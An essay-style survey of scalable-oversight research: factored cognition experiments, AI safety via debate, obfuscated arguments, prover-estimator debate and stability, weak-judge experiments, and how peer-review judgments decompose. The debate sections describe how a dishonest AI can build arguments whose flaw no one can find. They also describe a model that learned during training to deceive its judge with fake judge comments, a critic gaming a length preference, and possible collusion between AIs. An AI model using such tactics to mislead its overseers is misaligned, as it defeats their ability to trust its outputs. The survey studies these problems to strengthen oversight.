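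One mistake involved the false claim that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The quotations from the review described the characters as "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which fitted the claim. The reviewer meant immature adults, and this was clear from other parts of the review, such as a mention that one of them had graduated from college. No short quotation was enough to correct the impression. Ought describes these as cases where a claim looks more than 60% likely given the quotation and less than 10% likely given the whole review.

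True claims could fail for a similar reason. One paragraph of a favourable review described a series of small humiliations suffered by the film's heroine. The paragraph as a whole was clearly positive, but no single sentence revealed much about the film's quality. In the terms used for proteins, much of the meaning was an interaction effect. The second expert had a related problem, because a quotation can't show that evidence is missing. Ought found that judges had overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine false claims they accepted under one pass mark.

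Ought proposed larger arguments, better training for judges and rebuttals that could include explanations, and these would probably have helped. But each review was about a page long. Anyone could have read it in a few minutes and settled most of the claims, so dividing up the reading made an easy judgment hard.

### The textbook problem

Ought had anticipated a harder case in a 2018 talk, in which many people who have never studied mathematics at the level of a textbook must together solve an exercise from the middle of it, with 15 minutes each. A student who reaches that exercise has usually spent weeks on easier ones, learning both what the terms mean and which ideas tend to work. The workers can be sent a definition in a sentence, but they would have to develop the judgment that comes from using it 50 times themselves, and 15 minutes is too short for that.

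Passing on more text does not solve this. In Ought's scheme, a worker's message can include pointers to longer documents, which the recipient can open. This removes the limit on how much text a message can refer to, but the recipient still has only 15 minutes to understand it. Ought tentatively suggested having workers translate the relevant parts of the textbook into explicit statements, so that later workers could ask whether one statement implied another. The talk acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to do this, and that it resembles an older approach to AI, which tried to write knowledge down as rules and largely failed.

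Checking a finished solution is easier. A proof about eigenvalues, a concept from university algebra, might include the line λ² + λ + 1 = (λ + ½)² + ¾. Anyone who remembers school algebra can confirm that line without knowing what an eigenvalue is. Other lines require understanding the concept, and so does deciding whether the theorem is worth proving. An overseer's question about a research project is often more like these.

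### Would a large enough tree be able to reason about anything?

As Ought pointed out in the same talk, a tree of workers who send each other questions and answers can in principle do any computation, even if each worker follows only one simple rule. So if the tree fails on a problem, it must be because the workers could not find the right program by combining short tasks. They can use the tree to look for that program. A worker can first ask "What approach should we take to this problem?", spend most of the budget on that question, and then ask other workers to carry out the answer.

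Sceptics answer that finding the right division is most of the work. They argue that a real subproblem may be complex to solve but has a simple result. A chess player who wonders whether to move a bishop might study dozens of variations and conclude only that the move is terrible. Someone choosing between moves needs only that conclusion. But an hour of general thought about the same position produces many half-formed ideas that no short message can convey, and those ideas often suggest the next good question.

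A result can be long if the part that somebody needs to understand in order to use it is simple. For example, two workers could each produce a million digits, and a third could compare them digit by digit without understanding either list.

Thinking alternates between questions and answers, and a toy calculation shows why this matters when each worker's time is limited. Suppose each answer makes the next question better, so that a person's understanding grows by a fixed percentage with each answer. A worker with time for 30 questions, each adding 10%, multiplies their understanding by about 17. Someone who spends years on the problem and asks 10,000 questions, each adding only 0.1%, multiplies it by about 22,000. The numbers are arbitrary, but they illustrate how the time limit could matter even if other workers answer perfectly. Asking the tree for the best question does not avoid the limit,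 since choosing that question may require the same understanding. Information also gets lost between workers, because someone may discover a fact that matters more than the question they received but report only the answer.

Defenders of the idea reply that these objections assume a tree of ordinary size. A tree in which every worker consults two others, 99 levels deep, contains about 10^30 workers. Iterated amplification would only have to train a model to imitate this tree, one level per round. If the imitation were perfect, 99 rounds would be enough, and even 100 times as many might be feasible. A group that large could try huge numbers of possible divisions and keep those that worked, so it would not have to think as a person does. On this view, the failure of 41 programmers in a relay is almost no evidence about what 10^30 workers could do, and the same is true of a failure to solve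 the textbook exercise with a few hundred people.

The reply is logically sound, but it makes the claim very hard to test. If the failures of small trees aren't evidence against large ones, the successes of small trees can't be strong evidence for them either, and nobody can build a large tree to check. A developer would have to trust a model trained to imitate something that no one has observed. Large trees might also have problems that small ones don't. With 10^30 workers, some will produce messages that are wrong but very persuasive, and these are the messages that other workers are most likely to pass upwards.

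Some versions of the claim can be tested. If large trees work, accuracy should rise as trees get deeper, at least on some tasks that people find hard to divide. Ought's experiment was too small to detect this, but MAKER used more than three million calls to a cheap model, so cost is no longer the main obstacle. A fair version of the textbook test would need models that had not learned the subject, but current models have been trained on most textbooks. Researchers could use a newly invented branch of mathematics, or train a model on data that excludes a subject.

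Trying huge numbers of divisions also works only if someone can recognize a good one, as the burglar can when a dial on Simon's safe clicks. In mathematics, a worker can often check a proposed step, and these checks can guide a very large search. When the question is whether a line of research is promising, a worker may be unable to tell a good division from a bad one, and adding workers then produces more candidates without making it easier to choose between them.

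## Debate and arguments whose flaw nobody can find

A judge who sees only one part of an argument can't tell whether it is the part that matters. In debate, a second AI looks for that part and earns a reward for exposing a mistake. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Debate only works if the second AI can find the mistake, and a dishonest AI can sometimes build an argument whose mistake nobody can find.

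### One path through a large argument

One AI answers a question and defends its answer with subclaims that together imply it. Its opponent picks a subclaim to attack. The first AI then splits that subclaim in turn, and the two continue until they reach a claim simple enough for a judge to check. The judge's verdict on that claim decides the debate, and training rewards the winner.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that has written a large change to a program. Its opponent says that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first AI traces the function step by step, and the opponent disputes one step, a call to a library. The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the installed version works differently. The judge only has to check which version is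 installed.

If every claim splits in two and the debate lasts 20 rounds, the full argument ends in about a million simple claims. The judge checks only one of them, which is enough if the opponent chose well. A wrong answer has at least one false subclaim, which in turn has at least one false part, so the opponent can follow the false claims down to one that the judge can reject. If the answer is right and the first AI has argued correctly, every path ends in a true claim. In Simon's example of the safe, the opponent would be a burglar who can hear which dial is wrong. The 2018 proof that a limited judge can settle very large problems this way assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always tell which subclaim is false.

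### Physics debates with a dishonest side

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate by having people argue for right and wrong answers to physics problems. The first judges, recruited online, often judged poorly. To find judges who were careful but couldn't solve the problems themselves, the researchers then accepted only people who answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

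Dishonest debaters found several tricks, and Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to stop them. Some debaters made an ambiguous statement and later chose whichever meaning suited them. The new rules let the opponent question a dishonest debater's teammate who had seen the debate only up to that statement. Others made subclaims that were each true but misleading in combination. The honest side could then use the next round to debate the recombination step, meaning whether the subclaims supported the answer.

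They found no rule that stopped obfuscated arguments, which contain an error that nobody can locate, not even the debater making the argument. To build one, a debater chose a subclaim that sounded like something an honest debater might say. The subclaim would probably be true if the debater's answer was right, and had about a 50% chance of being true if the answer was wrong. The debater then defended it with further subclaims chosen in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater was either defending something true or had collected enough plausible falsehoods to support the wrong answer.

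A version in formal logic shows why this works. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and argues that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these steps is false. If A is true, the second step is false, because a true statement can't imply a false one. If A is false, the first step is false and the second is true, because in formal logic a false statement implies anything. An opponent who is certain that F is false but can't find out whether A is true doesn't know which step to attack. The debater can split both steps in the same way, and after ten rounds there are 1,024 steps, exactly one of which is false.

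Factoring large numbers is a more concrete example. A quick test can show that a number is not prime without revealing its factors, and nobody has published a practical way to factor a 2,048-bit product of two large primes. A debater who says such a number is prime can divide the possible factors into intervals and claim that each interval contains none. The opponent knows that one of these claims is false but can't say which without finding a factor. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular argument would fool a judge, because the opponent could explain that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it.

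The physics arguments were harder to dismiss. An expert might know the right answer from solving many similar problems, but that experience may not help them find the error in an argument that takes a completely different approach. Honest arguments also looked much like dishonest ones. One honest argument had about 30 claims when less than half of it was written out, and an error in any one of many claims could undermine it. The largest disagreement about any of its final claims was between 100% and 96% confidence. To rule for the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim, which Barnes and Christiano considered unreasonable to expect.

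The researchers believed they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied, but they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The study therefore shows more clearly that the strategy is available than how often it would succeed.

### A thousand steps and one mistake

Suppose a dishonest AI defends a false conclusion with an argument of 1,000 steps, all of which must be true for the argument to hold. Exactly one step is false, and neither the dishonest AI nor its opponent knows which. The opponent's best estimate is that each step has a 99.9% chance of being true, while the dishonest AI claims 100%. A judge who looks at one step can hardly distinguish these estimates, and a perfect check of that step would favour the dishonest AI 999 times in 1,000.

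Checking more steps raises the judge's confidence in the argument only slowly. In the table, the judge initially considers it equally likely that the argument has one false step or none, then checks steps at random and finds them all correct.

| Steps checked | Chance of having found a false step if there is one | Remaining chance that the argument is flawed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1% | 50% |
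| 100 | 10% | 47% |
| 500 | 50% | 33% |
| 900 | 90% | 9% |

The judge can't recover what the opponent knows from its estimates for the separate steps, either. If the opponent gives each of 1,000 steps a 99.9% chance of being true, a judge who treats the steps as independent would calculate a 37% chance that the whole argument is sound. The opponent knows the chance is zero, because the steps can't all be true together. Barnes and Christiano let debaters state how the answer to one question depended on another, so an opponent could express what it knew about how the steps relate, but the judge still had no easier way to confirm it.

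A judge needs a debate only when checking every step of an AI's argument is impractical. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that it often is, because a version of the argument that people can check may be far too long to write, even when the AI's own reasoning is short. If the AI could write out such a version, people, or a model trained to imitate them, could go through it instead of judging a debate.

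### Asking the prover to find the mistake

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate so that the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, gives an answer and splits it into subclaims. The opponent, the estimator, gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong, says whether the probability is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim further. The estimator then gives probabilities for the new subclaims. If these imply a different probability for the subclaim the prover split, the prover gains points if the change is in the direction it predicted and loses points otherwise. In the last round, human judgment replaces the estimates.

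The dishonest AI with 1,000 steps can no longer gain from its argument. The estimator gives each step a 99.9% chance of being true and predicts that exactly one is false. Suppose the prover picks a step and claims that 99.9% is too low, and human judgment then decides whether the step is true. The prover gains 0.001 points if the step is true and loses 0.999 if it is false. Since the prover doesn't know which step is false, its average gain is zero. If it did know, an estimator of similar ability could find out too.

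However, if all 1,000 of an honest prover's steps are true, a dishonest estimator can give the same probabilities and also say that exactly one step is false. The prover knows this is wrong, but can gain only 0.001 points by showing that any one step is true. The two situations look the same from the outside, so the method has to reject both arguments. An honest prover therefore needs an argument that small doubts about its subclaims can't overturn.

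The main theorem guarantees an honest prover a certain minimum average reward, whatever the estimator does, provided that the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is stable in this sense. The theorem also limits the reward a dishonest prover can get. For any prover strategy, some estimator holds the prover's average reward to roughly the same minimum multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly. A prover trained to maximise its reward should therefore answer nearly all questions correctly. The limit on dishonest provers holds even for unstable arguments, so the method may reject a true answer but should not reward lying.

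This estimator needs more computing power than the prover, by a factor that rises steeply with the number of subclaims it considers at once. One term in the theorem is 128 for two subclaims and about ten billion for ten, so the AIs would have to work through a long list of steps over many rounds. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but it constructs the estimator using the correct answers, which a developer would not have, so training would have to find it another way. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the theorem by redefining stability in terms of each subclaim's overall probability instead of its probability given the others.

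### Which arguments are stable

An argument is ρ-stable (ρ is the Greek letter rho) if

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

whenever the answer to each subclaim changes with a probability of at most ε. A small ρ means that the conclusion depends only weakly on any one subclaim. Stability is therefore a weak-coupling assumption, but it concerns the coupling between the subclaims and the conclusion. The subclaims can depend on each other in any way, because the inequality has to hold even for the most damaging combination of errors.

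The table shows how far the conclusion can swing if each subclaim has a 1% chance of being wrong.

| Argument | ρ | Largest chance that the conclusion is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 1,000 steps must be true | 1,000 | 100% |
| Most studies agree, 50 out of 99 | 50 | 50% |
| Most studies agree, two-thirds of a large number | 4 | 4% |

The last row is an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues about whether most studies find that a drug works. To overturn a two-thirds majority, a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong, which is a quarter of those in favour, so ρ is 4.

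*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) turns the condition into a rule of the debate. The opponent can object that an argument is too sensitive to small errors, and if the objection is correct, the first AI loses. Otherwise, the opponent picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument. If an AI falsely claims that two-thirds of the studies support a drug, at least a quarter of the studies it lists in favour must be wrong or misdescribed, so ten random checks will expose at least one about 94% of the time. In this protocol, honesty is the best strategy on every individual question, whatever the other AI does, whereas the guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds only on average over many questions.

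The number of debates needed grows roughly as ρ^d, where d is the number of levels in the argument. An argument with three levels of 99 subclaims each has 970,299 final claims, but if ρ = 4 at every level, on the order of 64 debates are enough. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that uses human judgment only for verdicts can do fundamentally better, so the importance of stability is not specific to one design. If every subclaim has to be true, ρ equals the number of subclaims at each level, and debate saves nothing over checking all the final claims.

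Arguments that rest on many separate pieces of evidence, as in much of empirical science, can be stable, but mathematical proofs usually aren't, since one wrong step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using computer-checkable proofs for the mathematical claims and debate for the rest. This could work well for a research project that uses both kinds of argument, provided someone has stated the mathematical claims correctly.

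Nobody has shown that arguments about alignment are stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open when stability holds in practice, and the examples in the two papers come from drug trials, programming and social science. There is reason to doubt that alignment arguments are stable. A claim that an AI system is safe may require that the tests covered the situations that matter, that the system behaved during them as it would in use, and that people interpreted the results correctly. If any of these conditions fails, the claim loses its support. With three conditions, ρ is 3, which is manageable. But if each condition depends on three others, and so on for six levels, there are 729 final claims and no shortcut to checking them. A developer could make the argument more stable by adding independent lines of evidence, but this works only if they don't share a weakness.

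### Experiments with weaker judges

Recent experiments test the simpler question of whether a critic helps a weaker judge at all. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used 976 programming problems and 120 abstract reasoning puzzles with coloured grids from ARC-AGI-2. A strong model proposed a solution and argued for it, a critic based on the same model agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the judge heard only the proposer. The table shows the change in the judge's macro-F1 score, in percentage points, when a critic took part. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to identifying correct and incorrect solutions.

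| Task | Debaters | Judge | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |

The last two changes could be due to chance, and the first fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. Critics helped when they were better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checked what they said. In the two pairs without a clear gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less for itself once a critic was involved. With gpt-oss-20B, the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking fell from 67–82% to 16–31%.

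These tasks are strongly coupled in one sense, because a single wrong line can make a whole program fail. But the critic can show that the program fails without finding that line. It names an input for which the program gives the wrong output, and the judge can work through that input. An obfuscated argument can't be tested this way. The debates also didn't break solutions down over several rounds, and removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference to the judge's score. Elasky and colleagues say that the concern about obfuscation doesn't directly apply to their set-up. The results are good evidence for using capable critics, but not much evidence about long arguments whose flaw nobody can find.

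Training is a harder test than judging finished answers, because a model in training can learn to exploit its judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Gemini 2.5 Flash model learned to solve competition-style mathematics problems with the weaker Flash Lite as its judge.

Without a critic, the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell as it learned to deceive the judge, for example by inserting fake comments from the judge. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed there. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between that figure and the peak without a critic.

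The critic also exploited the judge's preference for long answers. When its critiques had no length limit, it soon won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was right. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. In a separate experiment without a critic, Kenton and colleagues had the model divide its solutions into numbered steps. Accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell quickly, so making the steps visible was not enough to help this judge.

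In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models with one to eight billion parameters in prover-estimator debate, using questions about long texts. The prover hardly changed during training, and the estimator's probabilities did not reliably improve. In a sample debate, the subclaims drifted away from the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator's probabilities were nearly all close to 50%. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models can learn through training, but models this small may have been unable to split the questions sensibly. Guan and Hou did not test obfuscated arguments and do not think the result refutes the method.

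### When an interested party chooses the division

In debate, the AI that may be wrong also chooses how to split the question. It can make an easy question hard, for example by replacing a quick test for whether a number is prime with a search for its factors. By contrast, a protein does not rearrange its interactions to mislead the biologist who measures them, and Pratt & Whitney wanted its division of the engine to work. So in debate, even if there is a good way to divide a judgment, the overseer can't assume that the AI will offer it.

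If training rewards divisions whose flaws judges miss, the AI will tend to produce more of them, even without intending to deceive. Barnes and Christiano think iterated amplification may face the same limitation. A division might include questions that the model can't answer, and the overseer may be unable to tell the resulting wrong answer from a right one without expanding the whole tree of questions.

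Prover-estimator debate and the protocol from Li and colleagues both penalize the AI that chose the division if the argument is too fragile to check. The AI needs only one stable division to win, so it has a reason to look for one. An overseer could apply the same rule to an ordinary research report by treating a conclusion as unproven if it depends on a long chain of uncertain steps. Some true conclusions would fail this test, and an overseer who urgently needs an answer may be tempted to abandon the test.

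The rule also needs an opponent that tries to win. In the blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (the paper has the same title), Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that already misaligned AIs could easily collude to fool the judge. They therefore want to start debate training before the models are misaligned enough to do so.

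## Judging the quality of research

If AI systems do alignment research, an overseer has to decide which of their proposals to give computing time and which of their results to trust. Journals and funding agencies divide such decisions by asking referees to score a project's methods, originality and other qualities before giving an overall verdict. If the verdict is only a weighted sum of the scores, a different judge could give each score and a clerk could calculate the verdict.

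Studies of expert judgment mostly support adding separate scores to reach an overall rating. But in the studies of referees, the same person gave every score after seeing the whole proposal, so these studies test adding the scores but not dividing the scoring among several people.

### Why sums fit expert judgment so well

In 1968 the psychologists Paul Hoffman, Paul Slovic and Leonard Rorer studied how radiologists judge whether a stomach ulcer is malignant. The radiologists rated cases that combined six signs visible on an X-ray, and the researchers used analysis of variance to separate the main effect of each sign from the interactions between signs. Even for the radiologist who relied on interactions most, the largest of the 57 possible interactions accounted for only about 3% of the variance in the ratings. Doctors, by contrast, tend to describe this kind of diagnosis as reading a pattern,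 in which the meaning of one sign depends on the others.

Robyn Dawes went further in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). Weighted sums often predicted outcomes, such as how well students would do in graduate school, better than experts with the same information, and giving every factor equal weight was often enough. Dawes argued that this is because people are good at choosing and scoring the relevant information but bad at combining it. This is encouraging for factored oversight because it suggests having people score each factor and using a formula to combine the scores.

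A weighted sum can fit an expert's verdicts well even if the expert wasn't adding. If a higher score on any factor never makes the verdict worse, a weighted sum tends to match the verdict closely, whatever the real rule is. The ten strict requirements that systems nearly always meet are one example. The radiologists' result is stronger evidence because they saw unusual combinations of signs as well as common ones. Studies of real research can't include many unusual combinations, because few people submit a project that is brilliant in one respect and hopeless in another.

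### What grant referees do with thirteen criteria

*How do referees integrate evaluation criteria into their overall judgment?* (Hug, 2024) tested two views of peer review. On the first, reviewing is like judging wine or perfume. Referees consider many qualities and change the weights from case to case, so no formula can describe what they do. On the second, referees all apply the same simple rule to a few criteria. The study used 474 rating forms on 237 proposals from a funding scheme for doctoral students and postdocs. For each proposal, two referees from a pool of 31 had each scored 13 criteria and given an overall grade.

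Hug fitted several rules to the first referees' forms, then used those rules to predict whether the second referees gave one of the top two grades.

| Rule | Correct on first referees | Correct on second referees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Career potential must be excellent | 87% | 82% |
| Career potential and methods must both be excellent | 88% | 85% |
| Weighted sum of career potential and methods | 89% | 85% |
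| Weighted sum of all 13 criteria | 92% | 89% |

The last and most complex rule fit the data best, although its advantage over the two-criterion rules was about nine of the 237 proposals. Hug calls it complex because it uses all the information, but it is a plain sum. The regression had no interaction terms, so it could not have detected an interaction. One set of weights also described most verdicts by most referees, which counts against the comparison with wine.

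The two middle rows illustrate the caution about sums. One rule is an AND, in which good methods cannot make up for poor career potential, and the other is a sum, in which they can. On the second referees' forms, the AND was right about 202 proposals and the sum about 201. The choice of rule might decide the verdict for an applicant with outstanding potential and mediocre methods, but we can't tell from these data which rule the referees were using.

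A much larger analysis comes from the Swiss National Science Foundation. Würth, Milzow and Egger, in *Influence of Evaluation Criteria on Overall Assessment in Peer Review*, used 21,902 reviews of 7,139 proposals from 2012 to 2015. Reviewers had graded three criteria and the whole proposal from 1 to 6. The best-fitting sum was

overall grade = constant + 0.436 × methods and feasibility + 0.401 × scientific relevance + 0.221 × track record

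Methods and feasibility counted for more in biology and medicine, and the applicants' track record counted for more in mathematics, the natural sciences and engineering. A clerk who used the same weights in every field would therefore misjudge applications in some fields, even if adding up the scores is the right way to combine them.

Individual referees can also weight criteria differently. One reviewer may reject a very original paper because its experiments are thin, although most of the field would have welcomed it. In *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review*, Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia propose learning one map from criterion scores to recommendations for a whole conference. They allow any map, not just a sum, in which a higher score on a criterion never lowers the recommendation. From these they choose the one that minimizes the total absolute difference from the reviewers' actual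 recommendations. They applied the method to reviews from a large AI conference in 2017.

This is a reasonable way to find a recombination rule if the community's usual weighting is the standard. But it treats every departure from that weighting as an error. A reviewer who gave originality unusual weight because the paper's idea could open up a new field would look the same as one who chose the weights arbitrarily.

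### The halo effect

The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the halo effect in 1920, after noticing that army officers' ratings of their men's intelligence, physique, leadership and character were too closely correlated to have been made independently. An officer who thought well of a man in general rated him highly on everything.

Referees' scores show the same pattern. In Hug's data, each of the 11 criteria with a graded scale could on its own predict the first referees' verdicts with 77% to 87% accuracy. The regression statistics imply that roughly half to three-quarters of the variation in any of these criteria could be predicted from a proposal's scores on the others. One possible reason is a halo effect, and another is that strong applicants tend to write clear plans and get good letters. The study can't separate the two.

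If the halo effect is the reason, the evidence for dividing the work is weaker. A referee who likes a project may raise its score for methods, and the sum then matches the overall verdict because the verdict already influenced every score. This would make the criteria look less separate than they are and the sum look like a better rule than it is. Giving each criterion to a different judge would remove most of the halo effect, since someone who sees only the methods section can't be influenced by a famous applicant. But the weights learned from ordinary reviews might not apply to scores produced this way.

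A direct test would have a different referee score each criterion, then compare the sum of the scores with the verdict of people who had read everything. Neither Swiss study did this. Some criteria would probably be easier to judge separately than others. A referee can judge the clarity of a research plan from the plan alone, but needs to know the research question to judge whether the methods suit it.

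### Missing criteria and interacting criteria

A sum of scores may disagree with expert verdicts because it omits a quality that matters or because the qualities interact. Suppose rigor, importance and novelty are independent, and a project has even odds of having each. One reviewer scores rigor and another scores importance, but nobody scores novelty. In the first case, the project's true grade is the number of these three qualities it has. In the second, the grade is 1 if the project is both rigorous and important, and 0 otherwise. The sum of the two scores explains exactly two-thirds of the variance in the grade in both cases.

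If novelty is missing from the criteria, adding a third reviewer to score it solves the problem, and combining the first two scores differently won't help. If rigour and importance interact, a third reviewer doesn't help, but anyone who knows the rule can work out every grade from the existing scores. Training a flexible model to predict grades from those scores can help distinguish the two cases. If the model does much better than a sum, the criteria interact; otherwise, a criterion is probably missing.

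Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*. Their 42 tasks, drawn from seven fields ranging from mathematics to humour, were to predict which texts people had chosen, praised or rewarded. They compared three predictors. The first used only computer programs that check something definite, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. The second also used scores from a language model, which judged every text on one written criterion at a time, such as whether a paper compares its method with appropriate alternatives. The third was a language model trained on the texts themselves, with or without the criterion scores, whichever worked better.

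Several automated methods searched for good criteria, with corrections for clues unrelated to quality, such as the year of submission. The table gives the results for papers at machine-learning conferences. Each score is the chance that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Outcome | Programs | Programs and criteria | Trained on the text | Share captured by criteria |
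| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted | not given | 0.668 | 0.777 | 61% |
| Chosen for a talk or spotlight | 0.531 | 0.589 | 0.639 | 64% |
| Highly cited | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |

The last column divides the written criteria's improvement over guessing by the trained model's. For acceptance, this is (0.668 − 0.5) / (0.777 − 0.5) = 61%. On average across these tasks, written criteria missed 39% of what the trained model could predict, compared with 12% in mathematics and 14% in software. Among the other fields, only short stories had a gap as large as peer review's.

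The predictors had only titles and abstracts, so they couldn't check an experiment or a proof, whereas the human reviewers had the whole paper. Spangher and colleagues don't regard the gap for acceptance as settled, partly because their search for criteria on that task was only exploratory. Better instructions for the language model raised the criteria's best score to 0.694, which closed part of the gap. For talks and spotlights, undiscovered criteria could account for the entire gap. The gap for citations is too large for that, but all the papers in that test were old enough to be in the trained model's original training data, and the model may have recognised famous ones.

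The gap between the trained model and the listed criteria comes mostly from information missing from the list, not from interactions between the criteria. In predicting acceptance, neural networks that could combine the criteria scores in complicated ways reached 0.626 to 0.640, below the standard method's 0.668. A decision tree that applied different criteria to different kinds of paper also did worse than the standard method. On three tasks from other fields, allowing pairs of criteria to interact improved the score by at most 0.002.

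That is good evidence about the scores, but weaker evidence about the research. A criterion missing from the score sheet may be about how the parts of a paper fit together. For example, whether a method is an elegant answer to a question depends on the method and the question together, so separate scores for each do not capture it. The test also averages over thousands of papers, so a rare but decisive combination would barely affect the result.

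Novelty is a more ordinary missing criterion. A judge who reads one abstract at a time has nothing to compare it with and has to rely on the authors' description. Among rejected papers that the criteria overrated, 39% used the word "novel" in the abstract, compared with 28% of similar papers that the criteria judged correctly. Spangher and colleagues also gave the criteria-based predictor a crude record of how the most similar earlier papers had done. This closed 46% of the gap for citations but only 7% for acceptance, so unfamiliarity with the literature doesn't fully explain the acceptance gap.

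They noticed afterwards that written criteria missed about 30% of the predictable part of judgments on whole works, such as papers and stories, but only 13% for answers to a stated question. Within software, the criteria missed more when people decided whether to accept a change to a shared program than when they rated answers to a programmer's question. A stated question seems to supply part of the standard. An overseer who sets the question first and then asks whether the research answers it may have a judgment that is easier to divide, although someone still has to decide whether the question was worth asking.

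### Choosing between safety proposals

For AI safety research, the best evidence comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tests whether AI models prefer the same research proposals as experienced researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored them from 1 to 5. Each proposal went to four of them, who scored it independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

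Before the discussions, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. When a researcher reported strong confidence after a discussion, researchers who had not taken part in it agreed with that judgment 68% of the time. Agreement was below 60% for judgments made with less confidence or before discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept only the strongly confident judgments in which the two scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often any one proposal could appear.

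This left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers agree with the label on these pairs 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. Both figures apply only to the clearest cases.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time. The other models' results were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Baig and colleagues note that two of these models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. Doing well on such tests therefore did not ensure that a model would pick the proposals these researchers preferred.

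The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the researchers could discuss each proposal while each model worked alone. The researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the test measures whether the models agree with the researchers, not whether the researchers were right.

Giving the models the researchers' rubric, which explains what the scores mean, helped some of them a good deal.

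| Model | Without rubric | With rubric |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40% | 55% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46% | 48% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 59% |

With so few pairs, each figure is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so the smaller changes mean little. Even with the rubric, Fable 5 was 17 points below the researchers. This gap is consistent with the idea that written criteria leave something out, but part of it arose because the models focused on how well a proposal answered the original question, despite the rubric's instruction not to. When both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations suggested that they had chosen on this basis. Hiding the question improved their accuracy by 17 points, though on only 18 pairs.

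The models had the right criteria but gave one of them far too much weight, so the problem was neither a missing criterion nor an interaction. Showing the models less information fixed it. Separating subtasks can help in the same way it reduces a halo effect.

Comparing two proposals could also be split into separate judgments with little loss of accuracy. When Fable 5 scored each proposal without seeing the other, its scores implied the right preference 58% of the time, against 60% when it saw both together. An overseer with 100 proposals could have a model score them one by one instead of comparing all 4,950 pairs. This doesn't make the scores more reliable, and a proposal's value could still depend on whether a very similar one had already been funded.

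### What the researchers disagreed about

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had a language model sort the disagreements by cause.

| Cause of disagreement | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights for importance, tractability and novelty, or different ways of combining them | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
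| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Misreadings, confusing text and unknown earlier work make up 32% of the total and are well suited to separate subtasks. One worker could write down exactly what the proposal would do, and another could search for previous attempts. Neither needs to know whether the project is important, and each can report in a paragraph. The researchers did some of this informally in conversation, which suggests that judges who never exchange notes would repeat such mistakes.

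Disagreements about facts are easy to separate from the rest of a judgment but hard to resolve. Someone can ask a specialist whether a technique will work on larger models without describing the rest of the proposal. The specialist may not know, and two specialists may disagree as much as the original researchers did. Dividing the judgment at least shows where the uncertainty lies, and sometimes a small experiment can then settle the question.

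The 21% that concerned weights and combination is a problem of recombination. Two researchers can agree about every part of a proposal and still disagree about the proposal overall. More subtasks won't help them, because they need a rule for combining the answers. The overseer could impose one, as a funding agency does when it publishes weights. This would make the verdicts more consistent, but whether it would make them better depends on the rule.

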